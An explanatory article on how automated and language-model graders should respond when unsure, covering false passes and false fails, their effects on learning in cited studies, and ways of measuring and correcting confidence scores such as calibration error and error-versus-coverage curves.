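# How automated feedback should respond when it is unsure: hedged wording and asking the learner to explain

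## How automated feedback works and where it becomes unsure

Automated feedback is a judgement of a learner's work that software produces, usually within seconds. The work may be a sentence in a science lesson, an essay, a proof or a piece of code. Software can mark multiple-choice questions with an answer key, but no key covers every way of wording a free answer, so the software has to estimate whether the learner understood. Older systems do this with small statistical models trained on answers that people have marked. Many newer ones give the question, the answer and a marking guide to a large language model, the kind of general-purpose text system that runs chatbots.

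Both sorts make mistakes. In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) say accuracy is limited because students word things differently, scoring criteria are ambiguous, and human graders disagree with each other. In their test, a mid-sized open language model matched the human label on about 70% of school science answers. A system that marks thousands of answers will therefore be unsure about many of them, and its designers must decide what the learner sees in those cases.

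### One answer's path

Suppose a science exercise asks why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden spoon from the same drawer. A pupil writes, "Because the metal lets the heat out faster." The pupil may mean that heat flows quickly from the hand into the metal, which is right. Or the pupil may think that the metal spoon has lost its own heat to the room and is now colder than the wooden one, which is wrong because both spoons are at the same temperature.

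The sentence goes first to the system's classifier, which sorts answers into categories. Here the categories might be "heat flows out of the hand", "metal is a colder material" and "neither". The classifier picks "heat flows out of the hand" with a confidence of 0.6. Confidence is the system's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely its judgement is to be right. The simplest of several ways to compute it is to ask the language model for a number.

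A rule then turns the category and the confidence into a message. A crude rule displays the verdict, the judgement shown to the pupil, such as "Correct", regardless of the confidence. A more careful rule might display the verdict only when the confidence is above 0.8, and do something else below that. Finally, the pupil reads the message and moves on, rewrites the answer or complains to the teacher.

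A genetics unit for middle and high schools follows this process closely. In *Impact of an Adaptive Dialog that Uses Natural Language Processing*, Gerard, Holtmann and colleagues asked students why siblings look similar but not identical. They trained a classifier on 1,485 earlier answers to detect 17 ideas. Nine were vague, such as that siblings have different DNA, and eight were accurate, such as that alleles (variants of a gene) combine differently. Teachers wrote a prompt for each idea. If an answer contains several ideas, the system uses the prompt for the accurate one that the student can best build on. The student replies, gets a second prompt, and then revises the original explanation.

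Their rule also needed a fallback because some ideas, such as meiosis, were too rare in the training answers for the classifier to learn to detect. When the classifier cannot identify any ideas in an answer, the student gets a generic prompt to reflect and look again at the evidence in the unit. For 64 responses, the idea score never arrived, probably because the school's Wi-Fi had dropped, and those students received stock guidance written for the lowest-level answers, regardless of what they had written.

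Khan Academy, a non-profit that runs online courses, puts a conversation between the answer and the verdict. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, describes the format. A student solves a maths problem, and a chatbot then asks about the reasoning until the student has met every criterion in the marking guide, has used up four turns or leaves. A separate scoring module judges each criterion as met or not met from the whole conversation. Students may also change their first answer while they talk, according to Khan Academy's *What do interim assessments look like?*

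### Two sources of doubt

The 0.6 on the spoon answer reflects a real gap in what the pupil wrote. Another pupil might write, "both r the same temp but metal nicks the warmth out of ur hand quicker." Any teacher would accept that answer, but a classifier trained mostly on textbook wording might put it in the wrong category, or in the right one at 0.6. The same score can therefore come from an answer that is unclear to everybody or from a classifier that handles a clear answer poorly.

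Machine-learning researchers call doubt that comes from the input "aleatoric" and doubt that comes from the model's own limits "epistemic". Cong and colleagues point out that improving the model alone cannot remove aleatoric doubt, and that this doubt is especially common in short-answer marking because students write so little.

In Burleigh's data, three experts judged each of 2,100 scoring decisions from the Khan Academy conversations and split two to one on 213 of them, about 10%. The experts mostly agreed on these criteria, so they would presumably split more often on less clear-cut ones. Small language models were also less confident on the split decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence averaged 0.83 on those, compared with 0.91 on the unanimous ones.

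Burleigh replaced Haiku's scores on the 139 decisions it was least confident about with those of a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. Agreement with the expert majority rose from 0.21 to 0.47 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The larger model removed part of the doubt, but agreement was still far below the 0.83 Haiku reached on the decisions it was confident about. Some of the remaining doubt was probably real ambiguity, but it is hard to say how much because, as Burleigh concedes, long conversations could by themselves lower a model's confidence and slow the experts down. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) also acknowledges that nobody can fully separate doubt caused by a model's limitations from doubt caused by real ambiguity. A designer can't tell from a single confidence score which of the two is responsible.

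The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. If the answer is unclear, only the learner has the missing information, and a stronger model or a human marker reading the same eight words would have nothing more to go on. Only a question to the learner helps, such as "Where was the heat before the metal let it out?" *Exploring How to Improve Assessment with AI*, by Khan Academy's chief learning officer, DiCerbo, gives some figures on how much such questions reveal. Of 220 students who discussed an algebra problem with the chatbot, 20.0% showed no understanding at first but did by the end. Of 296 students who discussed a geometry problem, 36.1% did the same.

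Some of these students may have understood the idea only after working it out during the conversation or picking up a hint. In a separate test on 176 conversations chosen because a hint was likely, the chatbot gave one 65.9% of the time, and 6.1% when the system made it criticise its own reply before sending it. Even so, a fifth to a third of students is a lot to misjudge on a first answer.

A good follow-up question changes something so that the learner can't just repeat the first answer. *ProofPaths* (2026), which describes a system that interviews students about their proofs, gives a made-up example. A student states that every quadratic loss (a squared-error function that a program tries to make as small as possible) has exactly one lowest point. That is true only if the columns of data behind the function are independent. The system rates the point as partly understood and asks whether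 the claim holds for a set of data for which it fails. The student answers no, and the system rates the point as understood.

If the answer is clear and the classifier is weak, asking the learner to explain is the wrong response. The pupil who wrote about nicking warmth has already explained, and a request to explain again takes time and hints at a fault that isn't there. This case needs a better judge, which may be a larger model, a human, or the same model with better training data. *Strategies for Deploying Unreliable AI Graders in High-Transparency High-Stakes Exams* gives a good example of improving the training data. Azad, Chen and colleagues built a grader to mark beginners' plain-English descriptions of what a piece of code does, in a 600-student programming course at the University of Illinois. They first trained it on right and plausible wrong answers that staff and senior students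 had made up. Adding real homework answers raised its accuracy on the exam from 83.4% to 88.8%, apparently because the made-up answers only partly matched how beginners write.

### Counting the wrong verdicts

An incorrect verdict is either a false pass, which marks a wrong answer right, or a false fail, which marks a right answer wrong or flags sound reasoning as faulty. On the Illinois exam, human markers judged 51% of answers right. The grader passed 12% of the wrong answers and failed 9% of the right ones. In 100 answers, that would be about 6 false passes and 5 false fails.

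| | Marked right | Marked wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 46 | 5 (false fails) | 51 |
| Answer is wrong | 6 (false passes) | 43 | 49 |

The rows describe the grader, and the columns describe what a learner faces. Of the 48 students who saw "incorrect", 5 were right, so that verdict is mistaken about one time in ten. A student who sees "correct" has a similar chance of being wrong without knowing it.

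These numbers change once learners react to the feedback. The exam allowed three attempts at full credit, and every student with a false fail on the first attempt eventually got credit. But students who were wrong also used the extra attempts, often submitting a quite different answer in the hope that it was right. Among students who never submitted a right answer, the share who got credit anyway rose from 14.9% after one attempt to 32.9% after three.

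Readers should be careful with the phrase "false positive", whose meaning depends on what a system is looking for. Azad and colleagues use it for a false pass, because their "positive" is a right answer. When a detector looks for something bad, a false positive harms a student who did nothing wrong, as a false fail does. Zu, Fauss and Li, in the proceedings of the *Artificial Intelligence in Measurement and Education Conference (AIME-Con)* (2025), use the phrase for an essay that a person wrote and a detector labelled as AI-generated. In a misconception detector, a false positive is sound reasoning flagged as faulty.

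### Calibration, trust and reliance

A confidence score is only useful if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. About 80% of the verdicts that a system gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) show how far off the raw scores can be. They ran seven language models on three sets of science answers. Average accuracy was between about 69% and 78%, yet 86% of the confidence scores they pooled were above 0.8. A rule that displayed every verdict above 0.8 would have held back few of them.

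Trust is a learner's attitude towards the system, and reliance is acting on what it outputs. A learner can have one without the other, and both were measured in the Illinois course. For trust, Azad and colleagues asked students to rate how accurate the grading felt. Students rated the AI grader somewhat below the conventional programs that marked their multiple-choice and coding questions. They gave those programs only about 4 out of 5, even though the programs apply fixed rules and don't misjudge answers the way the AI grader can. Students' ratings of the AI grader had no detectable link to whether it had misgraded them.

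After all attempts, the grader had left 203 students without credit. They could see correct solutions beside their own answers and ask for a human to re-mark their work. Of the 69 who appealed, 4 had answered correctly, as had 3 of the 134 who accepted the verdict. Those 3 are a small case of over-reliance, which means accepting output that is wrong. The other 65 students who appealed made the opposite error by disputing correct verdicts. The appeal rates don't show that students could tell a mistaken verdict from a correct one, but this was a weak test because only seven of the verdicts were mistaken.

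### Five possible responses

A system that has sorted an answer and attached a confidence to it can do one of five things. Here is each of them for the spoon answer:

- Plain verdict: "Correct. Metal carries heat away from your hand faster than wood does."
- Hedged verdict: "This looks correct, but the automatic check is not certain. Make sure you have said where the heat comes from."
- Follow-up question: "You wrote that the metal lets the heat out. Where was that heat before?"
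- Deferral: "Your teacher will read this answer before it gets a mark."
- Model answer with no verdict: "Here is a full answer: both spoons are at the same temperature, but metal draws heat from your hand faster. How does yours compare?"

Which one fits depends on the confidence, on the source of the doubt and on what each kind of mistake would cost.

The plain verdict is the quickest to read, but it looks the same whether the confidence behind it was 0.6 or 0.99. A hedge is wording or a symbol that shows the verdict may be wrong. It helps only if the learner can act on that information, so the sample above includes the point to check.

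A follow-up question lets the system gather more evidence before judging a student's work, but it may give away the answer. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes a chat-based exam designed to reduce that risk. One model evaluates each student message and sends guidance, but never the reference material, to a second model that interviews the student. The marking guide also accounts for how much help the interviewer had to give.

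Deferral means passing a case to a human marker, which usually makes the learner wait. The practice is much older than language models. E-rater, an essay-scoring program from the American testing organisation ETS, withholds a score when it flags an essay as unscorable. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) marked only the answers on which it was confident and left the rest to human graders. Its coverage, the share of responses it marked itself, was 35% to 65% depending on the dataset, at a level Raikote and colleagues count as expert quality.

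A model answer with no verdict can't be a false pass or a false fail, because it leaves learners to judge their own work. But a pupil who thinks that metal is simply a colder material may see the words "metal" and "heat" in both the model answer and their own, and conclude that the two answers mean the same thing.

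## What wrong marks do to learning

How much harm a wrong mark does depends on what happens after the learner reads it. An exam usually ends with the mark. *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026), which describes a language model that marks handwritten exams, therefore treats the false fail as "the harmful error" and a false pass as lenient at worst. In practice work, the mark strengthens or weakens an idea that the student then carries into the next question. The best study of practice work found that both kinds of mistake did harm, and that the harm from false passes was harder to prevent.

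### The study

In *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, Li, Hsu and colleagues worked with volunteers from an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois in autumn 2021. As on the exam that Azad and colleagues studied, students described pieces of code in plain English and an automatic grader marked each description right or wrong. This grader was about 87% accurate, roughly the same as the course's teaching assistants. Whatever the mark, students also saw model answers and often a diagram of the code.

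The volunteers first answered a set of new practice questions and got this feedback on each. They then answered a second set without feedback, in which each question was a slightly changed version of one in the first set. Most of the changes reversed an operator, such as "<" to ">", so a student who understood the first version should have been able to describe the second. A right answer to the second version counted as learning. Each right answer earned 25 cents.

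To get enough wrong marks to study, the researchers set the marks for four practice questions in advance. Answers to two of the questions were always marked correct and answers to the other two incorrect, whatever the student wrote. Students learned this only at the end. Members of the team judged the answers themselves to identify which marks were wrong.

Some participants did all this in an online survey and others in a video interview. The analysis kept 36 surveys with six pairs of questions each, or 216 pairs, and 29 interviews with eight pairs each, or 232. The survey took a median of 23 minutes and had a button for reporting a suspected grading mistake. The interviews lasted 80 minutes on average. After each mark, the interviewer asked whether the student thought the answer was right and had the student talk through the feedback.

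### A causal model in place of random assignment

The researchers couldn't give false passes to students chosen at random, as an ideal experiment would, because a false pass requires a wrong answer and they couldn't make students write one. Instead, they compared false passes with wrong answers that the grader marked wrong, and false fails with right answers that it marked right.

Other differences could still distort the result. For example, students get a hard question wrong more often and also score lower on its changed version. Before collecting data, the researchers drew a diagram of which factors could affect which others. They used it to choose which factors to hold constant when estimating the effect with five regressions, a type of statistical model. All five controlled for the student, the question, its position in the set and the student's confidence. Two also controlled for factors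 such as the student's earlier trust in the grader.

The output is a prediction of how often students would have answered the changed question correctly if the grader had marked the first answer properly. A factor that nobody thought to include in the diagram could still bias this prediction. The fixed marks help reduce that risk because a student's wording could not influence the mark on those questions.

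### The effect on the next answer

These are the predicted chances of a right answer to the changed question:

| First answer and its mark | Survey | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, marked wrong | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Wrong, marked right (false pass) | 16.3% | 28.8% |
| Right, marked right | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| Right, marked wrong (false fail) | 36.3% | 61.7% |

A false pass more than halved the chance of a right answer in the survey and cut it by over a quarter in the interviews. A false fail nearly halved the chance in the survey, but the small drop in the interviews was not statistically significant.

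Measured in percentage points, false fails harmed survey participants more than false passes did (about 31 versus 21), so the study doesn't show that a false pass is always the worse mistake. But the survey figure for false fails is based on only 19 cases, compared with 52 for false passes, and false passes did harm in both settings.

Students' later wrong answers also differed between false fails and false passes. Of the 23 wrong answers to the changed questions after false fails, 22 still showed a correct understanding of the code. Students had typically reworded a good answer until it was too vague to be marked correct. After a false fail, one interviewee decided that the words "from list x" were unnecessary, although the course required that detail, and later lost a mark for leaving out the input. After false passes, 60% of the later wrong answers repeated the original mistake or contained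 more errors than before. Li and colleagues conclude that false passes damage students' understanding of the concepts more than false fails do.

### Why students miss a false pass

Part of the explanation is that students spend less time on the feedback after a pass. When the grader marked a wrong answer wrong, survey participants spent an estimated average of 4.8 seconds on the feedback. When it marked a wrong answer right, they spent 1.4 seconds less. Interviewees often skimmed or skipped the model answers after a pass, and many said they did the same with homework. Marking a right answer wrong had the opposite effect, raising the time spent on feedback by 133% in the survey and 34% in the interviews.

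Even among students who spent the same time reading the feedback, those with a false pass were less likely to admit that their answer was wrong. Some compared a wrong answer with the model answers and judged them similar. Interviewees acknowledged their mistake 73% of the time when the grader correctly marked a wrong answer wrong, but only 37% of the time after a false pass. In the survey, the rate fell from 75% to 20%. The survey figures are less reliable because the researchers had to exclude 17 of the 36 participants from this part of the analysis, who said they had noticed grading mistakes without reporting them.

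Students who recognised a false pass were more likely to get the changed question right. In the model, they did not differ significantly from students who had accepted a correctly given fail. If noticing the mistake helped them, a warning that leads students to notice it could undo much of the harm. But students who spot a mistake in their own answer may already understand the code better, and the regressions can only partly correct for that.

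Stronger students were no better protected from the effects of false passes. Among survey participants who expected an A, a false pass lowered the predicted chance of a right later answer from 45% to 19%. Among the others, it lowered the chance from 24% to 11%. The first drop is larger in percentage points, but both groups lost a little over half of their chance, so the difference may only reflect where they started. Stronger students also caught a smaller share of false passes in the survey, 18% against 28%. Li and colleagues suspect that they were more confident in their wrong answers and so more likely to believe a pass.

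One interviewee knew too little Python to judge whether the grader was right and agreed with it by default. Even after accepting that an answer was wrong, this student got little from the model answers. Warning such a student that a verdict is doubtful would probably not help without further teaching.

### Did explaining protect the interviewees?

False fails hurt survey participants but had no clear effect on interviewees. Li and colleagues suggest this was because interviewees had to explain how they had used the feedback and why they thought their answer was right or wrong. Explaining may have kept them from abandoning a correct answer that was marked wrong.

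Interviewees also spent longer on the feedback than survey participants, with a median of 31 seconds after a false fail compared with 14. Within each setting, students who spent longer did no better afterwards, which is evidence against time as the explanation. But time could still matter, because we can't learn much about the effect of reading for twice as long by comparing people who all read quickly. A researcher was present at the interviews, which may have made interviewees try harder throughout. Pay could matter too, because interviewees earned an hourly rate while survey participants got a fixed sum, which rewarded finishing fast. Students also chose which version to take part in.

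The study can't separate these explanations. Experiments that ask randomly chosen learners to explain their reasoning are a better test. In any case, the interviews gave only partial protection against false passes, since interviewees talked about their answers at length and still missed most of those they received.

### Students expect the other mistake

Students in the same course misjudged the kinds of mistakes the grader made. For *Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder* (2020), Hsu, Li and colleagues collected estimates of its error rates from 70 students. The grader was roughly 90% accurate. It marked 10% of right answers wrong, but students' average estimate was 48%. It marked 15% of wrong answers right, close to their average estimate of 17%. Even so, 19 of the 22 interviewees said they had never considered that it might mark a wrong answer right.

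Answers marked correct were right 76% of the time, and answers marked incorrect were wrong 94% of the time. The students guessed 85% and 55% on average, so they trusted the "correct" marks more, even though the "incorrect" marks were more reliable.

Passes are mistaken much more often than fails because most of the answers were wrong. The published rates imply that about 35 in 100 were right. The grader would pass about 31 of those 35, along with 10 of the 65 wrong answers, so nearly a quarter of its passes would be mistaken. It would fail about 55 wrong answers and only 3 or 4 right ones. On Azad and colleagues' exam, where about half the answers were right, each verdict was mistaken about one time in ten. A grader with the same error rates therefore gives less reliable passes when learners find the material hard, which is when they most need to know that they are wrong.

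False fails are also much more visible than false passes. About a third of Hsu and colleagues' interviewees had often heard classmates complain about false fails, and none had heard of a false pass from anyone else. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly notes that students don't usually complain about receiving points for a wrong exam answer, so nobody finds the mistake.

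The course's policies were consistent with the complaints. The instructor believed that false fails did more harm to the course than false passes, so he or she had tuned the grader to make fewer false fails and more false passes. Staff re-marked every exam answer that the grader had failed, even without an appeal, and let students keep points from false passes. For practice work, Li and colleagues later recommended the opposite balance, with fewer false passes and more false fails. Students may tolerate this in homework. Hsu and colleagues found that students who believed false fails were common were less satisfied with the exam questions, but found no such link for homework.

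### Does this hold for language models?

The grader in both studies was a simple statistical model that counted words and pairs of words. A language model isn't necessarily more accurate at this task. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which GPT-4 marked the same kind of question with 86% accuracy, against 86% to 88% for the word-counting approach. GPT-4 is now an old model and current ones may do better, but making false passes rarer wouldn't reduce the harm each one does.

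No published study seems to have repeated the comparison of false passes and false fails with a language-model grader. Orgill and colleagues gave 155 students a GPT-4 grader that also wrote feedback, and tested whether information about its accuracy changed students' opinions of it. Students who got the information rated the grading as more accurate. The experiment did not test how wrong marks affect learning.

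Two experiments on wrong explanations from language models are more relevant, and their results differ. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, randomly assigned 252 learners to maths feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, or to no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than those who got none. They also spent longer on the problems and reported more confusion, which suggests that they noticed the errors and worked things out for themselves. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no significant gain. That group is closer to an ordinary classroom, where an automated grader is wrong only some of the time.

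Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, put factual errors in the answers of a chatbot teaching introductory statistics. The 177 participants could check a textbook or search the web, and earned a small bonus for reporting errors. They had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an article from the lead researcher's university. Participants who encountered the errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who didn't.

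The difference may lie in how easy the errors were to see. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which examines language-model feedback on statistics exams, separates obvious errors from convincing ones. A student who wrote "0.30€" and is told the answer should have been "30 cents" will quickly see that the feedback is wrong. A beginner has no such clue when a fluent explanation of a statistical concept is false. A false pass is closer to the second case, since it matches what the student already believes.

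### Warning about a doubtful pass

A doubtful pass therefore needs a warning at least as much as a doubtful fail does. If a pupil mistakenly thinks that the metal spoon has lost its own heat to the room, and the classifier labels the answer "correct" with a confidence of 0.6, a pupil who sees only a pass has no reason to reconsider it. A pupil whose right answer is marked "incorrect" at least has a reason to read the explanation, and perhaps to object.

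Advice to students often covers only the pupil whose correct answer is marked wrong. Orgill and colleagues gave their students an information sheet explaining that the grader was occasionally wrong, so they should feel free to reword an answer it had failed. The sheet did not advise them to check answers that the grader had passed.

A general warning may be too weak to fill this gap. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) tested one with 252 seventh-graders at a school in Tokyo. Some pupils read that the maths tutor's cartoon fox could make mistakes, while the others read only that they should pay attention to its messages. The warned pupils asked the fox for more hints, 1.09 per step compared with 0.75, but their error rate and time per step did not change significantly. The increase is surprising, since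 these pupils had read that the fox could be wrong, but they may have wanted to clear up doubts about earlier hints. The fox made no mistakes, so the experiment couldn't show whether the warning helped pupils catch them. Cancelled classes also left the researchers without usable test results.

Constant doubt also has drawbacks. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every answer. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed, and the researchers concluded that the signal needed to be more credible.

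Another approach, suggested in the programming study, is for positive feedback to name what the grader gave credit for, which makes a misreading easier to see. For the spoon question, the message might be "Correct: you said that heat flows from your hand into the metal." A pupil who meant something else might then notice the error. The researchers did not test this idea, and it would still fail with students who read nothing after the word "correct".

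Putting a warning on every pass would also waste a lot of students' effort. In the course that Hsu and colleagues studied, about three in four passes were deserved, so students would mostly have been rechecking correct work. To warn mainly the students who passed by mistake, a system needs a confidence score that is lower for mistaken passes than for deserved ones.

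## Measuring how unsure the system is

Designers have three common ways to get a confidence score from a grading language model, and these methods can give quite different scores for the same answer.

### Three ways to get a number

For the pupil who wrote that the metal spoon feels colder "because the metal lets the heat out faster", the model must decide whether the answer meets the marking guide.

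The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence in its verdict. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues asked seven models for a whole number from 1 to 10, then subtracted 1 and divided by 9 to get a score between 0 and 1, so an 8 becomes 0.78. This takes only one grading and works with any model. But the number is just text that the model generates, and nothing ensures that it matches how often such verdicts are right. The scores also cluster near the top of the range. With GPT-OSS-120B, the best-calibrated of the seven models, most scores fell between 0.7 and 0.9 and fewer than 1% were below 0.6.

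The second method is to grade the same answer several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and count how often the gradings agree. If four out of five gradings are "yes", the verdict is "yes" with a confidence of 0.8. Five gradings cost five times as much as one, and on a yes-or-no question they can produce only three confidence scores: 0.6, 0.8 and 1. More gradings give a finer scale but cost more. Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026) graded every answer 20 times in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*. For 46 students and one assignment of 47 questions, that came to 43,240 gradings for each model setting they tried.

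When there are more than two possible marks for an answer, there are several ways to measure agreement between gradings. Suppose five gradings of one answer give the marks 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, and five gradings of another give 3, 3, 3, 2, 1. The most common mark has 60% of the votes in both cases. Entropy, which measures how widely the votes are spread over all the marks, is higher for the second answer (0.95 against 0.67), indicating more doubt. But the most common mark leads the runner-up by only one vote for the first answer and by two for the second, so the first is more doubtful by that measure.

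*How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 measures of uncertainty, using 14 models and 14 questions from essay writing, science and maths teaching. Entropy had the best average rank at separating right grades from wrong ones, just ahead of the share of votes for the top mark. All four measures that count votes beat the other ten, which are more elaborate and compare the wording of the reasons the model writes for each grade. The rankings varied more between questions than between models or prompts, so a measure that works well on one question may do worse on another.

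The third method is to read the probability of the verdict word. A language model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. At the verdict, the system can add up the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and similar variants. This also takes one grading, but some commercial models don't provide the probabilities. A deeper problem, which Cong and colleagues point out, is that the verdict is already determined by the time the model writes it, so the probability mainly reflects how fixed the output is. A model that has reasoned its way to the wrong verdict may write it with a probability close to 1.

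### Calibration error

Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how far confidence scores are from actual results. To compute it, researchers take verdicts that people have checked and sort them into bands by confidence. In each band, they find the gap between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that were right. They then average the gaps, giving each band a weight equal to its share of the verdicts:

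$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\right|$$

Here *n* is the total number of verdicts and *n_b* is the number in band *b*. This invented example has 100 verdicts in three bands:

| Confidence band | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.65 (13 of 20) | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 (21 of 30) | 0.10 |
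| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.86 (43 of 50) | 0.10 |

The calibration error is 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.09. Perfect calibration would give 0, and Raikote and colleagues treat anything below 0.1 as acceptable. The system in the table is slightly underconfident in the lowest band and overconfident in the other two.

By this measure, asking the model to report its own confidence worked best in the seven-model test, and it also takes the least computation. Its average error was 0.166, compared with 0.229 for repeated grading and 0.235 for the probability of the verdict word. Self-reported confidence had the lowest error on all three sets of science answers, for both the smaller and the larger models. Its error averaged 0.197 for the smaller models and 0.142 for the larger ones. Even GPT-OSS-120B, with an error of 0.100, only just reached the level that Raikote and colleagues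 call acceptable.

Repeated grading did badly because the gradings nearly always agreed. All five matched in 89.5% of cases, which gave those verdicts a confidence of 1, but accuracy averaged no more than about 78% on any of the three sets. At least half of the wrong verdicts must have been unanimous, because at least about 22% of all verdicts were wrong and only about 11% involved any disagreement.

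### Correcting the numbers

If a model's confidence is too high in a regular way, a formula can bring it down. Temperature scaling is the simplest such correction. It starts from the model's raw score for each possible grade, *z*, and divides every score by one number, the temperature *T*, before turning the scores into probabilities:

$$P(g) = \frac{e^{z_g/T}}{\sum_h e^{z_h/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, one below 1 pushes them apart, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and "no" 0.05, a temperature of 2 lowers the 0.95 to 0.81, while a temperature of 0.5 raises it to above 0.99. A verdict that started at 0.60 would fall to 0.55 at a temperature of 2. Temperature changes the probability attached to a verdict but never the verdict. To choose the temperature, researchers try many values on answers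 that people have already marked and keep the one with the lowest calibration error.

Raikote and colleagues did this for CHiL(L)Grader, their partly automated marking system, on three sets of short answers:

| Answers | Error before | Error after | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| University data mining | 0.270 | 0.094 | 0.337 |
| Engineering | 0.097 | 0.046 | 1.816 |
| School science | 0.089 | 0.084 | 1.170 |

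The largest error was underconfidence, although they describe models like theirs as heavily overconfident. On the data-mining answers, the best temperature was well below 1, so the model had been more reliable than its scores suggested. Applying the correction from the engineering course would have made those scores worse. Each new set of questions therefore needs its own marked answers, which a teacher with a new question doesn't have.

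Correction can also change which method looks best. Cong and colleagues used a related technique, Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. They fitted it on a tenth of 4,562 school science answers and tested it on the rest, with a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B. Repeated grading now had the lowest error of the three:

| Method | Raw error, Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues | Corrected error, Cong and colleagues |
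|---|---|---|
| Model reports a number | 0.166 | 0.051 |
| Repeated grading | 0.229 | 0.029 |
| Probability of the verdict word | 0.235 | 0.096 |

The two columns come from different models and answers, so the drop from left to right doesn't measure the effect of the correction. But the change in order suggests that a designer with no marked answers should probably ask the model for a number, while one with a few hundred marked answers has reason to try repeated grading as well.

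Although the average gap between confidence and accuracy was low for repeated grading, it reached 0.279 in the worst band. A learner whose answer falls in that band gets a misleading confidence score.

### Error against coverage

A system can be perfectly calibrated without helping to decide whom to warn. In the invented example above, 77 of the 100 verdicts were right. A system that gave every verdict a confidence of 0.77 would have a calibration error of 0, but its scores would not distinguish doubtful verdicts from safe ones. The scores also need to be lower for wrong verdicts than for right ones.

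Correcting the scores doesn't help with this. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that any adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the accuracy of the most confident verdicts unchanged. Temperature scaling is such an adjustment when there are only two possible verdicts. It makes a score of 0.8 mean an 80% chance of being right, but it can't move a wrong verdict below a right one that scored lower.

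To see how good the order is, researchers plot error against coverage. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives the standard definitions. If a system faces *N* questions, answers *C* of them correctly and *E* wrongly, and holds back on the rest, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{C+E}{N}, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{E}{C+E}$$

In the invented example, a system that decides everything has coverage of 100% and an error of 23%. If it makes no decision on the lowest confidence band, coverage falls to 80% and error to 20%. If it decides only the top band, coverage is 50% and error is 14%. These points form a curve, and the faster the error drops as coverage shrinks, the more useful the confidence score is. A useless score would give a flat curve at 23%.

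The curves for the seven models were nearly flat. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen right verdict had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than chance. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 66.8% with self-reported confidence. For the larger models, the probability of the verdict word separated right from wrong verdicts slightly better than self-reported confidence did on two of the three sets of answers, even though it was worse calibrated. With the error kept at 5%, the best combination of model and method could decide only 19.5% of the school science answers.

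Cong and colleagues got much better results by adding information from outside the grading model. They grouped answers with similar meanings and counted a new answer as ambiguous if it was close to a group in which people had marked some answers right and others wrong. They trained a second, small statistical model to combine this ambiguity score with all three confidence scores and the length of the answer. Accuracy rose from 70.4% on all answers to about 90% after they set aside the 40% of answers with the lowest combined confidence. A version without the ambiguity score improved less. However, they trained the second model on about 450 human-marked answers to the same kind of questions, so part of the gain may come from that extra training.

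Raikote and colleagues report that CHiL(L)Grader can mark 35% to 65% of answers automatically at expert quality, which they define as a score of at least 0.80 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Their detailed results support a narrower claim. The system passed 0.80 on the data-mining answers when it marked 35.1% of them automatically, and on the engineering answers when it marked 44.6%. On school science it peaked at 0.764, below that threshold. The data-mining result is also based on only about 46 automatically marked answers out of 131.

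For the engineering answers, raising the minimum confidence from 0.5 to 0.8 increased agreement with human markers from 0.672 to 0.840 but reduced coverage from 90.3% to 44.6%.

All these studies pool passes and fails, and none reports whether confidence is lower for false passes than for deserved ones. A designer with marked answers can check this by drawing one curve for the answers the system passed and another for those it failed.

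### Mistakes that every grading repeats

Repeated grading detects only the mistakes that a model makes some of the time. Some mistakes have the same cause every time, such as a badly worded marking guide. In the programming course that Korthals and colleagues studied, students lost a point under one guide if they did not "explicitly mention division by zero". GPT-4o often penalised students who had written that you cannot divide by 0. When the researchers reworded the guide to accept any such explanation, the share of wrong scores on that question fell from 45% to 14%, although the second figure comes from newer models. Grading an answer 20 times with the old guide would mostly have repeated the mistake.

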